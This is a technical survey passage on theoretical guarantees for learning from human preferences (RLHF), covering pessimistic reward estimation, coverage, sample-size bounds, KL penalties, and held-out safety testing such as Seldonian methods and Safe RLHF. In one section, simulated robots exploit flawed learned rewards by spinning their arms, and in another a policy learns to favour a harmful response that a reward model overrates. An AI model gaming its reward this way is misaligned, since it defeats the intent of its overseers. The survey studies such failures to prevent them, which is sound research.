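The algorithm picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value, so the middle difference is never positive. By Lemma 3.1, the true weights are in the confidence set with probability at least 1−δ. When they are, no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value, so the last difference is not positive either. This leaves the first difference, which is at most 2f times the coverage term.

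For a greedy policy, the last difference can be large, because the policy's estimated value can far exceed its true value. Pessimism removes the need to estimate the rewards of bad responses accurately, so the data only have to be informative about the best policy.

The coverage term can be large even in simple cases. Suppose the best response differs from the reference by 1 in a single feature, and a fraction p of the comparisons are between responses that differ by 1 in that feature and in no other. The term is then 1/√p. If one comparison in a hundred tests the feature, the term is 10, and the same bound on the loss requires 100 times as many comparisons as it would if every comparison tested the feature.

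The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of the best one on both sides of the bound. So even if the data don't cover the best policy at all, the algorithm still does nearly as well as any policy they cover well.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in general. For suitable features and large enough n, every algorithm has a loss of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem, where Λ is an upper limit on the problem's coverage term. Their construction has d/3 prompts with three responses each. At each prompt, response 1 is either slightly better or slightly worse than response 2, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve response 1. With too few of these comparisons, an algorithm cannot reliably determine which of the two is better. The lower bound matches Theorem 3.2 in d, n and Λ. But the rewards in the construction are small,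 so the bound does not show that the loss must also grow with 1/γ.

### Choosing the reference vector

The reference vector v can decide which policy the algorithm returns. Suppose the parcel robot's owner compares only the dry and wet routes, so that every comparison tests the direction (0, 2, −2). With v = 0, the penalties on both routes become very large as λ approaches zero, because their rewards include the untested weight of a delivery. Staying at the door has no features, so it has no penalty. The robot therefore stays there, with a loss of 5.

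If v is instead the wet route's feature vector, (1, 3, 2), the dry route differs from it by (0, 2, −2), so the coverage term is 1. Staying at the door now has the enormous penalty. With enough comparisons the robot takes the dry route, and the weights (−10, −1, −1.5), which fit the same comparisons, no longer make it stay at the door.

As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend setting v to the feature vector that appears most often in the data. This works for the robot but fails in their own four-response example. Response 2 appears in every comparison, so v = (1, 0, 0). With f = 0.03 and n = 10,000, responses 3 and 4 have penalties of about 3, and the policy picks response 1 whichever way the single comparison went. Its loss is always 1, which is worse than the greedy policy's average. Theorem 3.2 still holds, but the coverage term grows like √n and cancels the benefit of more data.

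Subtracting v does not change a greedy policy, because every response loses the same amount. It can change a pessimistic policy, because v changes the penalties, so the paper's remark that subtracting v does not change the policy is correct only in the greedy case. A good reference v is one that the comparisons connect to the best policy, but the user does not know which policy is best.

### How many comparisons the bound needs

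The number of comparisons depends heavily on γ, for which the paper gives two formulas. Lemma 3.1 states γ = 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)), but its proof has 2LB in place of LB in both exponents, as do the theorems on split rankings and nonlinear rewards. The proof needs 2LB because each reward lies between −LB and LB, so two rewards can differ by as much as 2LB. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) derive the same exponent in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*.

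Suppose the largest gap is 5, as between the robot's dry route and staying at the door, so that 1/γ is about 150. With d = 10, δ = 0.05, λ = 0, and both C and the coverage term set to 1, a bound of 0.1 on the loss requires

n = (10 + 3.0) × 150.4² / 0.1² ≈ 29 million

comparisons. With the exponent printed in the lemma, the answer would be about 264,000, so the misprint matters by a factor of more than 100.

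| Change from the example above | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| None | 29 million |
| Loss bound of 1 instead of 0.1 | 294,000 |
| Confidence of 99.9% instead of 95% | 38 million |
| 4,096 features instead of 10 | 9.3 billion |
| Largest gap of 6.9 instead of 5 | 1.3 billion |

A gap of 6.9 means people prefer the better response 99.9% of the time. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that one response to a language-model prompt can often dominate another almost completely, which makes bounds of this type uninformative. In the short formula in the paper's introduction, C√((d + log(1/δ))/n), C includes a factor of 1/γ. Since 1/γ is always at least 4, setting C to 1 makes the bound too optimistic.

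A coverage term of 1 is also optimistic. If the comparisons test ten features equally often, one at a time, the term for a difference of length 1 is √10, and the number of comparisons needed rises from 29 million to 290 million. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 labels for their summaries. With 60,000 comparisons and the original favourable settings, the bound is 2.2, on a scale where the worst possible loss is 5.

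Part of this number comes from the proof, because Lemma 3.1 treats every comparison as though it had the largest possible gap. Li and colleagues replace this worst case with the slope at each pair's estimated gap, and obtain a pessimistic bound for fixed data that grows at most with √(1/γ) instead of 1/γ. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that reduces 29 million to about 195,000. If every pair in the dataset has a large gap, some dependence on the gap is unavoidable, because each answer is easy to predict and so reveals little about the gap's exact size.

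A learner that chooses which responses people compare can avoid the exponential growth. Researchers disagree about why earlier bounds had it. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, call the exponential factor an artifact of loose analysis and remove it from the leading term of their bound. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* attributes it to a real limitation of the existing algorithms and changes how the learner explores. Neither result helps a developer who can only use comparisons already collected.

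### What a user can calculate

The unspecified constant C appears in f as well as in the final bound, so running the algorithm exactly as the theorem describes requires choosing a value for C. If f is too small, the confidence set may exclude the true weights more often than δ allows, and if it is too large, the policy becomes needlessly cautious.

This problem is the easiest of the three to fix. The concentration inequality in the proof has explicit constants. Keeping them, and using the fact that each choice is a yes-or-no outcome, gives a bound for λ = 0 of

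(1/γ) × √( (d + 2√(d·log(1/δ)) + 2·log(1/δ)) / n ) × coverage term

With the same settings as before, this raises the requirement from 29 million comparisons to 61 million. To calculate γ, the user still has to guess the largest possible gap, and the comparisons don't guarantee that the guess is high enough.

The coverage term is harder to handle because it contains the best policy's features, which the user doesn't know. The user can replace the term with its largest value over all policies, which depends only on known quantities. The resulting bound is valid but useful only when the comparisons cover every policy well. In that case the greedy policy satisfies the same bound, so pessimism doesn't improve the guarantee.

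A different guarantee has no coverage term. With probability at least 1−δ, no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value relative to the reference, so the value the algorithm computes for its chosen policy is a lower bound on how much that policy improves on the reference. If 0.03 were a valid f in the four-response example, the user would know with 95% confidence that response 4 is at least 0.07 better than response 3. The true difference is 0.1. Bayesian REX tried to provide a similar lower bound on a particular policy's performance, but here the probability comes from people's choices and needs no prior. The guarantee does not bound policy loss, since a much better policy could exist.

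Pessimistic RLHF with a linear reward therefore has a high-probability guarantee. Given a limit on the reward gaps, a user can calculate a lower bound on the policy's performance relative to a reference. The bound on policy loss, however, generally depends on quantities the user cannot observe.

### Rankings of more than two responses

Zhu and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the reward from rankings. One splits each ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT does, and the other applies maximum likelihood to the whole ranking under the Plackett–Luce model. Both estimates converge, and both give a bound on the policy's loss when combined with pessimism. In these theorems n is the number of rankings, so a ranking of nine responses counts as one observation even though it contains 36 pairs. This correctly accounts for the dependence between pairs from the same ranking.

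For rankings of K responses, the bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of K² that the bound for split pairs lacks. At K = 9 the factor is 81, so guaranteeing the same loss takes 6,561 times as many rankings. Taken literally, the theorems give a better guarantee for splitting rankings into pairs.

The paper's other evidence favours the full likelihood. As n grows, its estimate has a smaller variance, because it uses the correct probability of each ranking instead of treating the pairs as separate choices. In simulations with three random features and up to 500 rankings, it also had a smaller error as n grew, and its advantage was larger at K = 9 than at K = 4. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the K² factor probably reflects a loose analysis. Neither method removes the need for pessimism, since the example in which the greedy policy fails uses two-response rankings.

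The printed proofs for rankings also contain an error. They bound the squared length of a noise vector by a quantity that does not grow with n, although the vector has at least n entries. The argument from the two-response proof fixes this without changing the results.

Longer rankings contain more information, so a good bound should tighten as rankings get longer. Lee and colleagues proved such a bound for a learner that selects the responses to be ranked. With T rounds and K responses in each, the bound on the loss is of order d/√(TK), so going from two responses per round to eight halves it. Their algorithm adds responses to the set as long as doing so raises the average uncertainty that the ranking would resolve.

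### Trajectories and demonstrations

People who compare robot behaviour judge whole trajectories. The theory extends to these comparisons by replacing the features of a response with the total features of a trajectory. The exponent in γ then becomes 2HLB, where H is the number of steps. If two trajectories can differ in reward by at most 0.5 per step, the largest gap over ten steps is 5, which again requires 29 million comparisons. Over twenty steps, the largest gap is 10, and the requirement rises to about 630 billion. The theorem also assumes that the user knows how actions change the state, because the algorithm must calculate each policy's average features.

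*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) relaxes two of these assumptions. It allows a general class of reward functions defined on whole trajectories, and it estimates the dynamics from data. The algorithm follows the same principle, building a confidence set around the maximum likelihood estimate and planning for the worst reward in it.

Zhu and colleagues also considered people who compare single actions by the return from acting optimally afterwards. Maximum likelihood can estimate these optimal action values. Pessimism is difficult here because the algorithm needs a lower bound on the value of every candidate policy, and the comparisons reflect only returns under the optimal policy. Zhu and colleagues left this case open. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* later covered a related model, in which people compare actions by how far each falls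 short of the best action.

The same mathematics applies to demonstrations. In maximum-entropy IRL, when actions have predictable results, a demonstration is equivalent to the first choice in a Plackett–Luce ranking of every trajectory the demonstrator could have taken. Zhu and colleagues used this connection to derive what they describe as the first sample-size bound for maximum-entropy IRL. Combined with pessimism, the bound compares the learned policy with the best policy, whereas Ziebart and colleagues' argument compared it with the demonstrator.

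Demonstrations can cover more than comparisons do. When the parcel robot's owner takes the dry route, she rejects both the wet route and staying at the door, so her choice is evidence about the reward's weight on a delivery. Under the model, she would stay at the door about 0.5% of the time, and how often she does so reveals how much she values a delivery.

This coverage adds a factor to the bound equal to the number of possible trajectories, and the number of demonstrations required grows with the square of that factor. The robot has three possible trajectories, so the bound requires nine times as many demonstrations. With two actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 trajectories, and the multiplier exceeds one million. Zhu and colleagues suggest that splitting each demonstration into pairwise choices could reduce the factor.

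### Neural reward models

RLHF developers normally train the whole reward network, so its features change and the reward is not linear in its parameters. An appendix to the paper extends the error bound to such models, provided that the reward, its gradient and its curvature all have known limits. If α₁ limits the gradient and α₂ the curvature, the expression under the square root becomes

(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + (λ + α₂/γ + α₁α₂B)B²

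where d now counts all the trainable parameters. A linear reward has α₂ = 0, which gives back the original lemma. For any other reward, the terms containing α₂ remain however large n becomes. With a largest gap of 5, α₁ = 1, B = 2.5 and a curvature limit of only 0.001, the bound on the error never falls below 0.98 times C. Zhu and colleagues left open how to make it shrink to zero. They did show that the true parameters minimise the training loss when the data are unlimited, but that says nothing about the error at a given n.

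*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proves a guarantee for policy performance without assuming a linear reward. The guarantee holds for any class of bounded reward functions that contains the true one, and it replaces d with a measure of how many distinguishable functions the class contains. It still requires the dataset to cover a good policy. With a large neural network, a user cannot verify that the dataset has this coverage or that the class contains the true reward function.

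The pessimistic algorithm is also hard to run on a neural network, because finding the worst reward in the confidence set becomes a difficult optimisation problem. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) aims for a similar effect by changing the training labels. After each reward model update, the method moves each comparison's label towards the model's prediction. Rarely seen responses have little influence on the model before their labels soften, so a single mistaken choice, like the one between responses 2 and 3, cannot push a reward to its limit.

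Zhu and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT's KL penalty works as a form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy close to responses like those in the data, but their theorem does not cover this. The penalty depends on how often the starting policy gives a response, whereas the confidence set depends on what people have compared. For example, a parcel robot's starting policy might stay at the door 1% of the time even though its owner has compared only the routes. The KL penalty would allow the robot to stay there more often, while a pessimistic algorithm with the wet route as its reference would rule out staying.

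## 2023 to 2026: whether pessimism is needed and what a small reward error implies

Zhu and colleagues' bound on policy loss requires a pessimistic algorithm and comparisons that cover a good policy. Other researchers have tried to remove one of these requirements. A learner that chooses which behaviour people compare can collect the comparisons its data lacks. With fixed data, counting the KL penalty as part of the goal can make pessimism unnecessary, but the guarantee then applies to reward minus the penalty instead of reward alone.

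### Learners that choose their own comparisons

In the online version of the problem, the learner runs two policies in each round and a person picks the better of the two trajectories. Regret is the running total of the policies' losses, averaged over the two policies in each round. If both of the parcel robot's policies take the wet route for 50 rounds and the dry route from then on, regret stops growing at 50. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to the number of rounds, T. Most regret bounds for preference learning grow with √T, so the average loss per round falls like 1/√T.

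Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a bound on regret does not bound the loss of the last policy. A robot that takes the dry route for 999 rounds and stays at the door in the last one has an average loss of only 0.005, but its last policy has a loss of 5. Instead of using the last policy, the user can keep all the policies and pick one at random at the start of each run. The expected loss of this mixture is the regret divided by the number of rounds, T, so a high-probability bound on regret also gives a high-probability bound on that expected loss.

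Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first regret guarantee for this problem. Their learner keeps a posterior over the rewards and the effects of actions. In each round it draws two samples, computes the best policy for each, and asks a person to compare the results. The guarantee averages over the prior and is asymptotic, so it doesn't bound the regret after any particular number of rounds. It also assumes that the probability of choosing one result over another rises linearly with the gap in return. To keep that probability at or below 1 for the robot's largest gap of 5, it can rise by at most 0.1 per unit. A person would then pick the dry route over the wet one at most 60% of the time, compared with 73% under Bradley–Terry.

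Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, used the Bradley–Terry model and proved bounds for a finite number of rounds. Their reward is linear in known features of the whole trajectory, so it can depend on the order of events. When the learner also has to discover how actions change the state, the bound is of order

(√d + H² + S)√(dT) + √(SATH)

for d features, H steps, S states and A actions. With 3 features, 5 steps, 20 states and 4 actions, this is about 101√T, leaving out constants and logarithms. Bringing the average loss down to 0.1 would take about a million rounds.

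*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to general classes of preference functions, with a regret bound that also grows with the square root of the number of rounds. But it defines regret by the chance of winning a comparison, which can favour a policy with a lower average return. Suppose one policy always returns 4, while another returns 5 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the second wins about 66% of comparisons, although its average return is −5.5.

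Both algorithms are impractical to run because they search for the most informative pair among all the policies that might still be best. Even 20 states with 4 actions each allow 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, deterministic policies.

### Guarantees for algorithms that can run

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, avoided this search by converting comparisons into rewards for an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm:

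1. Run a random policy once and keep the trajectory as a reference.
2. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory, check whether all the plausible reward functions nearly agree on how much better or worse it is than the reference. If they do, return that gap without asking anyone.
3. Otherwise, have people compare the two trajectories many times, and convert the share of wins into a gap.
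4. Discard reward functions that fit the answers badly.

With probability at least 1−2δ, the final policy has a loss of at most ε. The algorithm needs no more practice runs than it would with known rewards, and the number of human answers is of order

d² / (α²g²)

Here α is the smallest slope of the choice model, and g is the error in rewards that the reinforcement-learning algorithm can tolerate. The number d is the eluder dimension, roughly how many mistakes a learner can be forced to make before it has identified the reward function. For a linear reward, d is about the number of features. With d = 3, a largest reward gap of 5 and g = 0.02, people would have to give about 500 million answers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

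This is a high-probability bound on the loss of a returned policy, and it has no coverage condition because the algorithm explores for itself. It assumes that the true reward belongs to the chosen class and that repeated answers about the same pair are independent. The second assumption would probably fail if the same person gave all the answers, because she would tend to repeat herself.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the choice model is unknown. For example, if people pick the better trajectory 73% of the time, the reward gap between the two trajectories is 1 under Bradley–Terry but 2.3 under the linear choice model that Novoseller and colleagues' assumption would require for the robot.

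Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, explored by adding Gaussian noise to the estimated rewards and values. Planning with a noisy reward is an ordinary planning problem, so each round takes a reasonable amount of computation. Their learner compares a trajectory from its newest policy with one from the previous policy, and asks a person for a preference only if randomly drawn reward functions differ enough in how they compare the two. Wu and Sun criticise the common practice of comparing two trajectories from the same policy, because these become more alike as the policy converges.

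Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also add noise to the reward, but they allow any reinforcement-learning algorithm that reliably finds a nearly optimal policy to do the planning. A second version only explores, and they bound the loss of the policy it returns. Their comparison of regret bounds below omits constants and logarithms. In it, κ is the inverse of the smallest slope, written earlier as 1/γ.

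| Work | Regret | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | κd√T | Finite states, impractical to compute |
| Chen and colleagues | d√(HT) | Linear dynamics and choice model, impractical to compute |
| Wu and Sun | d³√(κT) | Linear dynamics |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | √(κd³T) | Linear reward, any dynamics the planner can handle |

Without its logarithmic factors, the last bound would guarantee an average loss of 0.1 after 15 million rounds, given ten features and a largest gap of 5. The full theorem multiplies by log(dT/δ)³ under the square root. At δ = 0.05, this raises the requirement to about 500 billion rounds, even with the remaining constant set to 1.

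Posterior sampling can also start from comparisons that people have already made. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a dissertation by Agnihotri (2025), describes a method that models how competent those people are and then collects new comparisons online. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) gives a high-probability bound on such a learner's simple Bayesian regret, which is the loss of the final policy averaged over the prior. The bound depends on how likely the initial data are to yield a good policy. A person whose preferences are improbable under the prior could still get a policy with a much larger loss than this average.

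### Fixed data and general rewards

An online learner can be optimistic about behaviour it knows little about, because it will correct any overestimate by trying the behaviour. A learner with only fixed data can't do this, which is the standard argument for pessimism in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which extended pessimism to general reward classes, also shows that learning from comparisons requires stricter coverage than learning from observed rewards. Suppose the state is just the step number, the data come from choosing between two actions at random, and the target policy always takes the first. The target policy takes that action twice as often as the data do at each step, so over ten steps it produces its trajectory 1,024 times as often. If people rated every step, the relevant factor would be 2. When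 they compare only whole trajectories, the data may have to cover the trajectory itself, and the paper proves lower bounds showing that some such condition is necessary.

Computation is again an obstacle for methods that subtract an explicit penalty equal to the largest disagreement between any two plausible rewards. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls computing this penalty intractable for general function classes, because it requires searching over all pairs of reward functions for each trajectory.

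### Why a KL penalty helps greedy methods

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that plain maximum likelihood is enough if the goal includes the KL penalty. A policy's regularised value is its expected true reward minus the usual KL penalty of strength τ, and its regularised loss is the shortfall from the highest possible regularised value. Their algorithm fits a reward by maximum likelihood, then uses Ziegler and colleagues' formula to find the best policy for that reward under the penalty. They call this greedy because it uses the estimated reward without adjustment. Unlike Zhu and colleagues' greedy policy, the resulting policy can still give every response that the reference policy can.

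Two properties of the KL penalty make this possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any reward gives each response at most exp(1/τ) times as often as the reference policy does, so comparisons that cover the reference policy also cover every candidate policy to some extent. The policy also changes smoothly with the estimated reward, so a small error causes very little loss. For example, suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, their true reward gap is 1, and τ = 1. Estimating the gap as 1.1 gives a regularised loss of 0.00095, and estimating it as 1.2 gives 0.0037, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. Since the squared error in the reward falls like 1/n, the regularised loss does too, whereas Zhu and colleagues' bound falls like 1/√n.

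For the Bradley–Terry model, Wu and colleagues prove that the regularised loss is at most ε with probability at least 1−δ if the number of comparisons is at least

(6/τ) × exp(2/τ + 1) × C × log(N/δ) / ε

Here N is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C measures how well the comparisons cover pairs of responses from the reference policy, and it equals 1 if the frequencies in the data match that policy exactly. Unlike Zhu and colleagues' theorem, this one has no unspecified constant. With a million candidate rewards, C = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the theorem gives the figures in the last column below. The other columns follow from the formula for the optimal policy.

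| Penalty strength τ | Largest increase in a response's probability | Largest possible gain in average reward | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.24 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 0.46 | 300,000 |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 0.85 | 300 million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 0.99 | 13 trillion |

The guarantee is practical only when the penalty keeps the policy very close to the reference policy. At τ = 1, the reference policy has a regularised loss of at most 0.125 before any training, so a bound of 0.1 adds little.

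### Reconciling the result with the failure of greedy maximum likelihood

In Zhu and colleagues' four-response example, one misleading answer makes the greedy policy perform badly at every n. Adding a KL penalty does not fix this. With τ = 1 and a reference policy that gives all four responses equally often, the regularised greedy policy's regularised loss after the misleading answer is still about 0.60, however large n becomes.

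The coverage assumption in Wu and colleagues' theorem rules out this example, because nobody has compared the fourth response with anything and C is therefore infinite. If people instead compare responses drawn from the reference policy, every response appears in proportion to its probability, and a single answer loses its influence as n grows. The faster rate comes from the KL penalty.

The objective differs too. A policy can have no regularised loss and still have a large policy loss, because the penalty holds it near the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the best response with probability p, then

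policy loss ≤ regularised loss + τ × ln(1/p)

With p = 1%, the second term is 4.6τ. To guarantee a policy loss of 0.1, the user could require a regularised loss of 0.05 and set τ to about 0.011. With the other settings unchanged, Wu and colleagues' formula would then require more than 10⁸⁵ comparisons. The theorem gives a high-probability guarantee for standard RLHF, assuming perfect optimisation, but it provides almost no useful guarantee on the policy loss that Zhu and colleagues bounded.

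Wu and colleagues also prove that if the learner collects comparisons online, its total regularised regret grows only with log T. In their simulations, with six possible responses and τ = 1, greedy sampling had slightly more regret than methods that deliberately explore. The simulations used a strong penalty, the setting where the theory is most favourable to greedy sampling.

### What pessimism still improves

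Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, studied a pessimistic algorithm that lowers each response's estimated reward according to how rarely the response appears in the data. They assume the learner sees noisy rewards instead of comparisons. For S prompts and A responses, the regularised loss is at most of order SAC/(τn) under a strong penalty and √(SAC/n) under a weak one, where C is now the coverage of the best regularised policy. If SAC = 100 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.01 at τ = 1 and 0.1 at τ = 0.1, and weakening the penalty further does not raise it. They prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

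Pessimism therefore replaces the factor exp(2/τ) with a coverage term. If the reference policy gives each response with probability at least 1%, that term can't exceed 100, while the exponential grows without limit as τ approaches zero. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that greedy sampling performs as badly as its bound allows.

The same contrast appears in tasks with several steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) proves a bound for a greedy method that is exponential in both 1/τ and the number of steps H. Adding pessimism gives a bound that grows as H⁷, which is better for long tasks, though this factor is already ten million at ten steps. According to the paper, other structural assumptions can also remove the exponential dependence without pessimism.

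For online learning with observed rewards, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, proved a bound for greedy sampling that does not depend on the eluder dimension d. It has a factor of exp(2/τ) where the bound for optimistic exploration has d. Ignoring logarithms and constants, at d = 1,000 greedy sampling has the better bound only if τ is above about 0.29. They also proved similar results for learning from comparisons.

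Changing the algorithm does not remove the need for coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound, in terms of coverage, for every method that relies on comparisons of responses from the base policy. If that policy gives the best response once in a million attempts, 100,000 comparisons will probably not include it, and neither optimism nor pessimism about the other responses can show how good it is.

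Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, returned to policies that always give the top-ranked response. He proved that their expected loss falls exponentially with the number n of comparisons drawn from the reference policy, far faster than 1/n. The main condition is that under every candidate reward, the best response beats all others by at least some fixed margin. A small error in the estimated reward then doesn't change which response ranks first.

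That condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose the parcel robot knows every weight except the penalty for a wet tile, which could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. The dry route returns 5 and the wet route returns 7 minus twice the penalty. They tie at a penalty of 1, so this range of candidates has no fixed margin, even though the true penalty of 1.5 has one. The same problem arises whenever the candidate rewards vary continuously and differ in which response is best, as they normally do in a neural network. Kang's result explains fast learning when the candidates are well separated, but a user can't assume that they are.

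### A small average error and a large loss

These theorems give the number of comparisons needed for a small loss. In practice, a developer usually has a trained reward model, knows its error on test data, and wants to know how well a policy trained with that model will perform. The answer depends on how far the policy moves from the data.

Suppose a language model produces a harmful response to a prompt once in 1,000 attempts. The harmful response has a true reward of 0 and all others have 0.5. A reward model scores the others correctly but assigns the harmful response a reward of 1. Its average error on the language model's responses is 0.001. The policy that maximises the learned reward always produces the harmful response, so its loss in true reward is 0.5, the largest possible.

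A KL penalty may not prevent this. At τ = 0.05, the trained policy gives the harmful response 96% of the time, with a KL divergence of 6.4 nats, which is within the range Ziegler and colleagues used.

A sufficiently small error does guarantee a small loss. If every response makes up at least a fraction 1/M of the data, no policy can give a response more than M times as often as the data do. The average error under any policy is then at most M times the error on the data. The learned policy can gain from errors that overrate its own responses and from errors that underrate the best policy's, so

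policy loss ≤ 2M × average error on the data

In the example, M is 1,000, and an average error of 0.00005 would guarantee a loss of at most 0.1. But for any fixed average error above zero, a bad response can be so rare that overrating it doesn't push the average above that level. A developer who knows only the average error therefore can't bound the policy's loss.

The calculation also suggests a different penalty. The chi-squared divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of their probability under the policy divided by their probability under the reference policy, minus 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

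average error under the policy ≤ √( mean squared error on the data × (1 + chi-squared) )

The policy that gives the harmful response 96% of the time has a chi-squared divergence of about 914 and a KL divergence of 6.4 nats. If training used a chi-squared penalty with the same strength of 0.05, the policy would give the harmful response only 0.6% of the time. However, the penalty would suppress a rare but excellent response just as strongly.

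### Reward models that learn the wrong features

Tien and colleagues' simulated robots show how such errors arise. In the reaching task, the policy that failed despite an accurate learned reward folded its arm and spun very fast. The reward model had correctly ranked folding the arm without spinning below reaching the target, so the comparisons contained evidence against part of this behaviour. But the model scored folding the arm while spinning far above reaching the target.

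The true reward in this task depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the actions. The reward model also received the angles and speeds of the joints, which have no direct effect on the true reward. Tien and colleagues measured how sensitive the learned reward was to each input. The learned reward increased with the vertical offset between hand and target, although a larger offset should have lowered it. It also increased with the speed of one joint, and a spinning arm moves fast enough to receive a very high learned reward.

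To test whether the extra inputs caused the failure, the researchers removed them a few at a time. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. With the extra inputs present, reinforcement learning also moved the robot's behaviour much further from that in the training data, as measured by KL divergence. In the scratching task, the learned reward similarly favoured particular movements of two joints, and the robot turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch.

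Across the experiments, a reward model's test accuracy did not correlate strongly with the resulting policy's performance, and changes that raised accuracy sometimes made the policy worse. Some reward models with over 99% accuracy still produced bad policies.

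## 2019 to 2026: testing a trained policy on held-out data before release

A developer who can't predict a policy's performance from its reward model can test the finished policy on held-out prompts and release it only if it passes. By using statistical methods, the developer can limit how often a bad policy passes.

### An algorithm that can decline to return a model

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, turned this idea into a general method. They called it the Seldonian framework, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. The user defines a function g that is positive when a model behaves unacceptably, and picks a tolerated probability of failure δ. The designer must then supply an algorithm a that satisfies

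P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data and the only source of randomness. The user doesn't have to know g for any particular model, as long as data can provide an estimate of it. A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to train a candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test in step 3.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g.
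4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or below, and "no solution found" otherwise.

Returning no solution counts as acceptable behaviour, because the user can keep the existing system.

One experiment adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, under the constraint that a new dosing policy must not increase low blood sugar compared with the current one. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that did increase it, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it could improve on the current policy with one to five months of data.

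The framework covers only the behaviour that g measures. An earlier version, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), already warned that the framework does not address undesirable behaviour the user never considered.

### Safe RLHF and its limit on average cost

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced the constraint that later researchers combined with this framework. They asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each response safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. C gives more harmful responses a higher cost.

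The labels determine where zero lies on the cost scale. In addition to the usual Bradley–Terry loss, training includes the term

−log σ(s × C)

for each response, where σ is the logistic function and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. This is equivalent to comparing the response with an imaginary one of cost zero, on the border between safe and unsafe. A harmless response with a cost of −2 adds 0.13 to the loss. If every cost rose by 5, the comparisons would fit equally well, but this term would grow to 3.05.

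Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. Training maximises

(average reward) − λ × (average cost)

and adjusts λ as it goes, raising it when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below.

Over three rounds of training, the method reduced the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. In the second and third rounds, people searched for new harmful prompts. The crowdworkers also judged the final model more helpful than the original.

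Meeting the constraint during training does not guarantee that the model will meet it on new prompts. The model has adapted to the training prompts, so its average cost on them tends to be lower than on new prompts. Even without overfitting, training that brings the measured average to exactly zero leaves no margin for error, and the true average is about as likely to be above zero as below it.

Repeated checks add a further bias. Suppose a model's true average cost is 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The average measured on 256 responses has a 19% chance of being zero or less. If training includes independent checks of 20 equally unsafe versions of the model, there is a 98% chance that at least one appears to satisfy the constraint.

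### Adding a margin and a test

Chittepu and colleagues put Safe RLHF into the Seldonian framework in 2025. Their method, HC-RLHF (High-Confidence Safe RLHF), trains the candidate under a stricter constraint:

(average cost) + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

where τ is the user's limit and

K = 4 × t_B/√B + 2 × t_m/√m

B is the number of responses in a training batch, m is the number of prompts in the final test, and t_B and t_m are values from Student's t-distribution, both about 1.3 for δ = 0.1. The multipliers 4 and 2 are rules of thumb that worked well. If B is 128, as the paper's settings suggest, and m is 4,000, K is about 0.50, so training aims for an average cost half a standard deviation below the limit. The final test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations, so most candidates that meet the stricter training constraint should pass.

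The test itself takes little work. The candidate answers each held-out prompt, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm computes

U = (average cost) + t × (standard deviation) / √m

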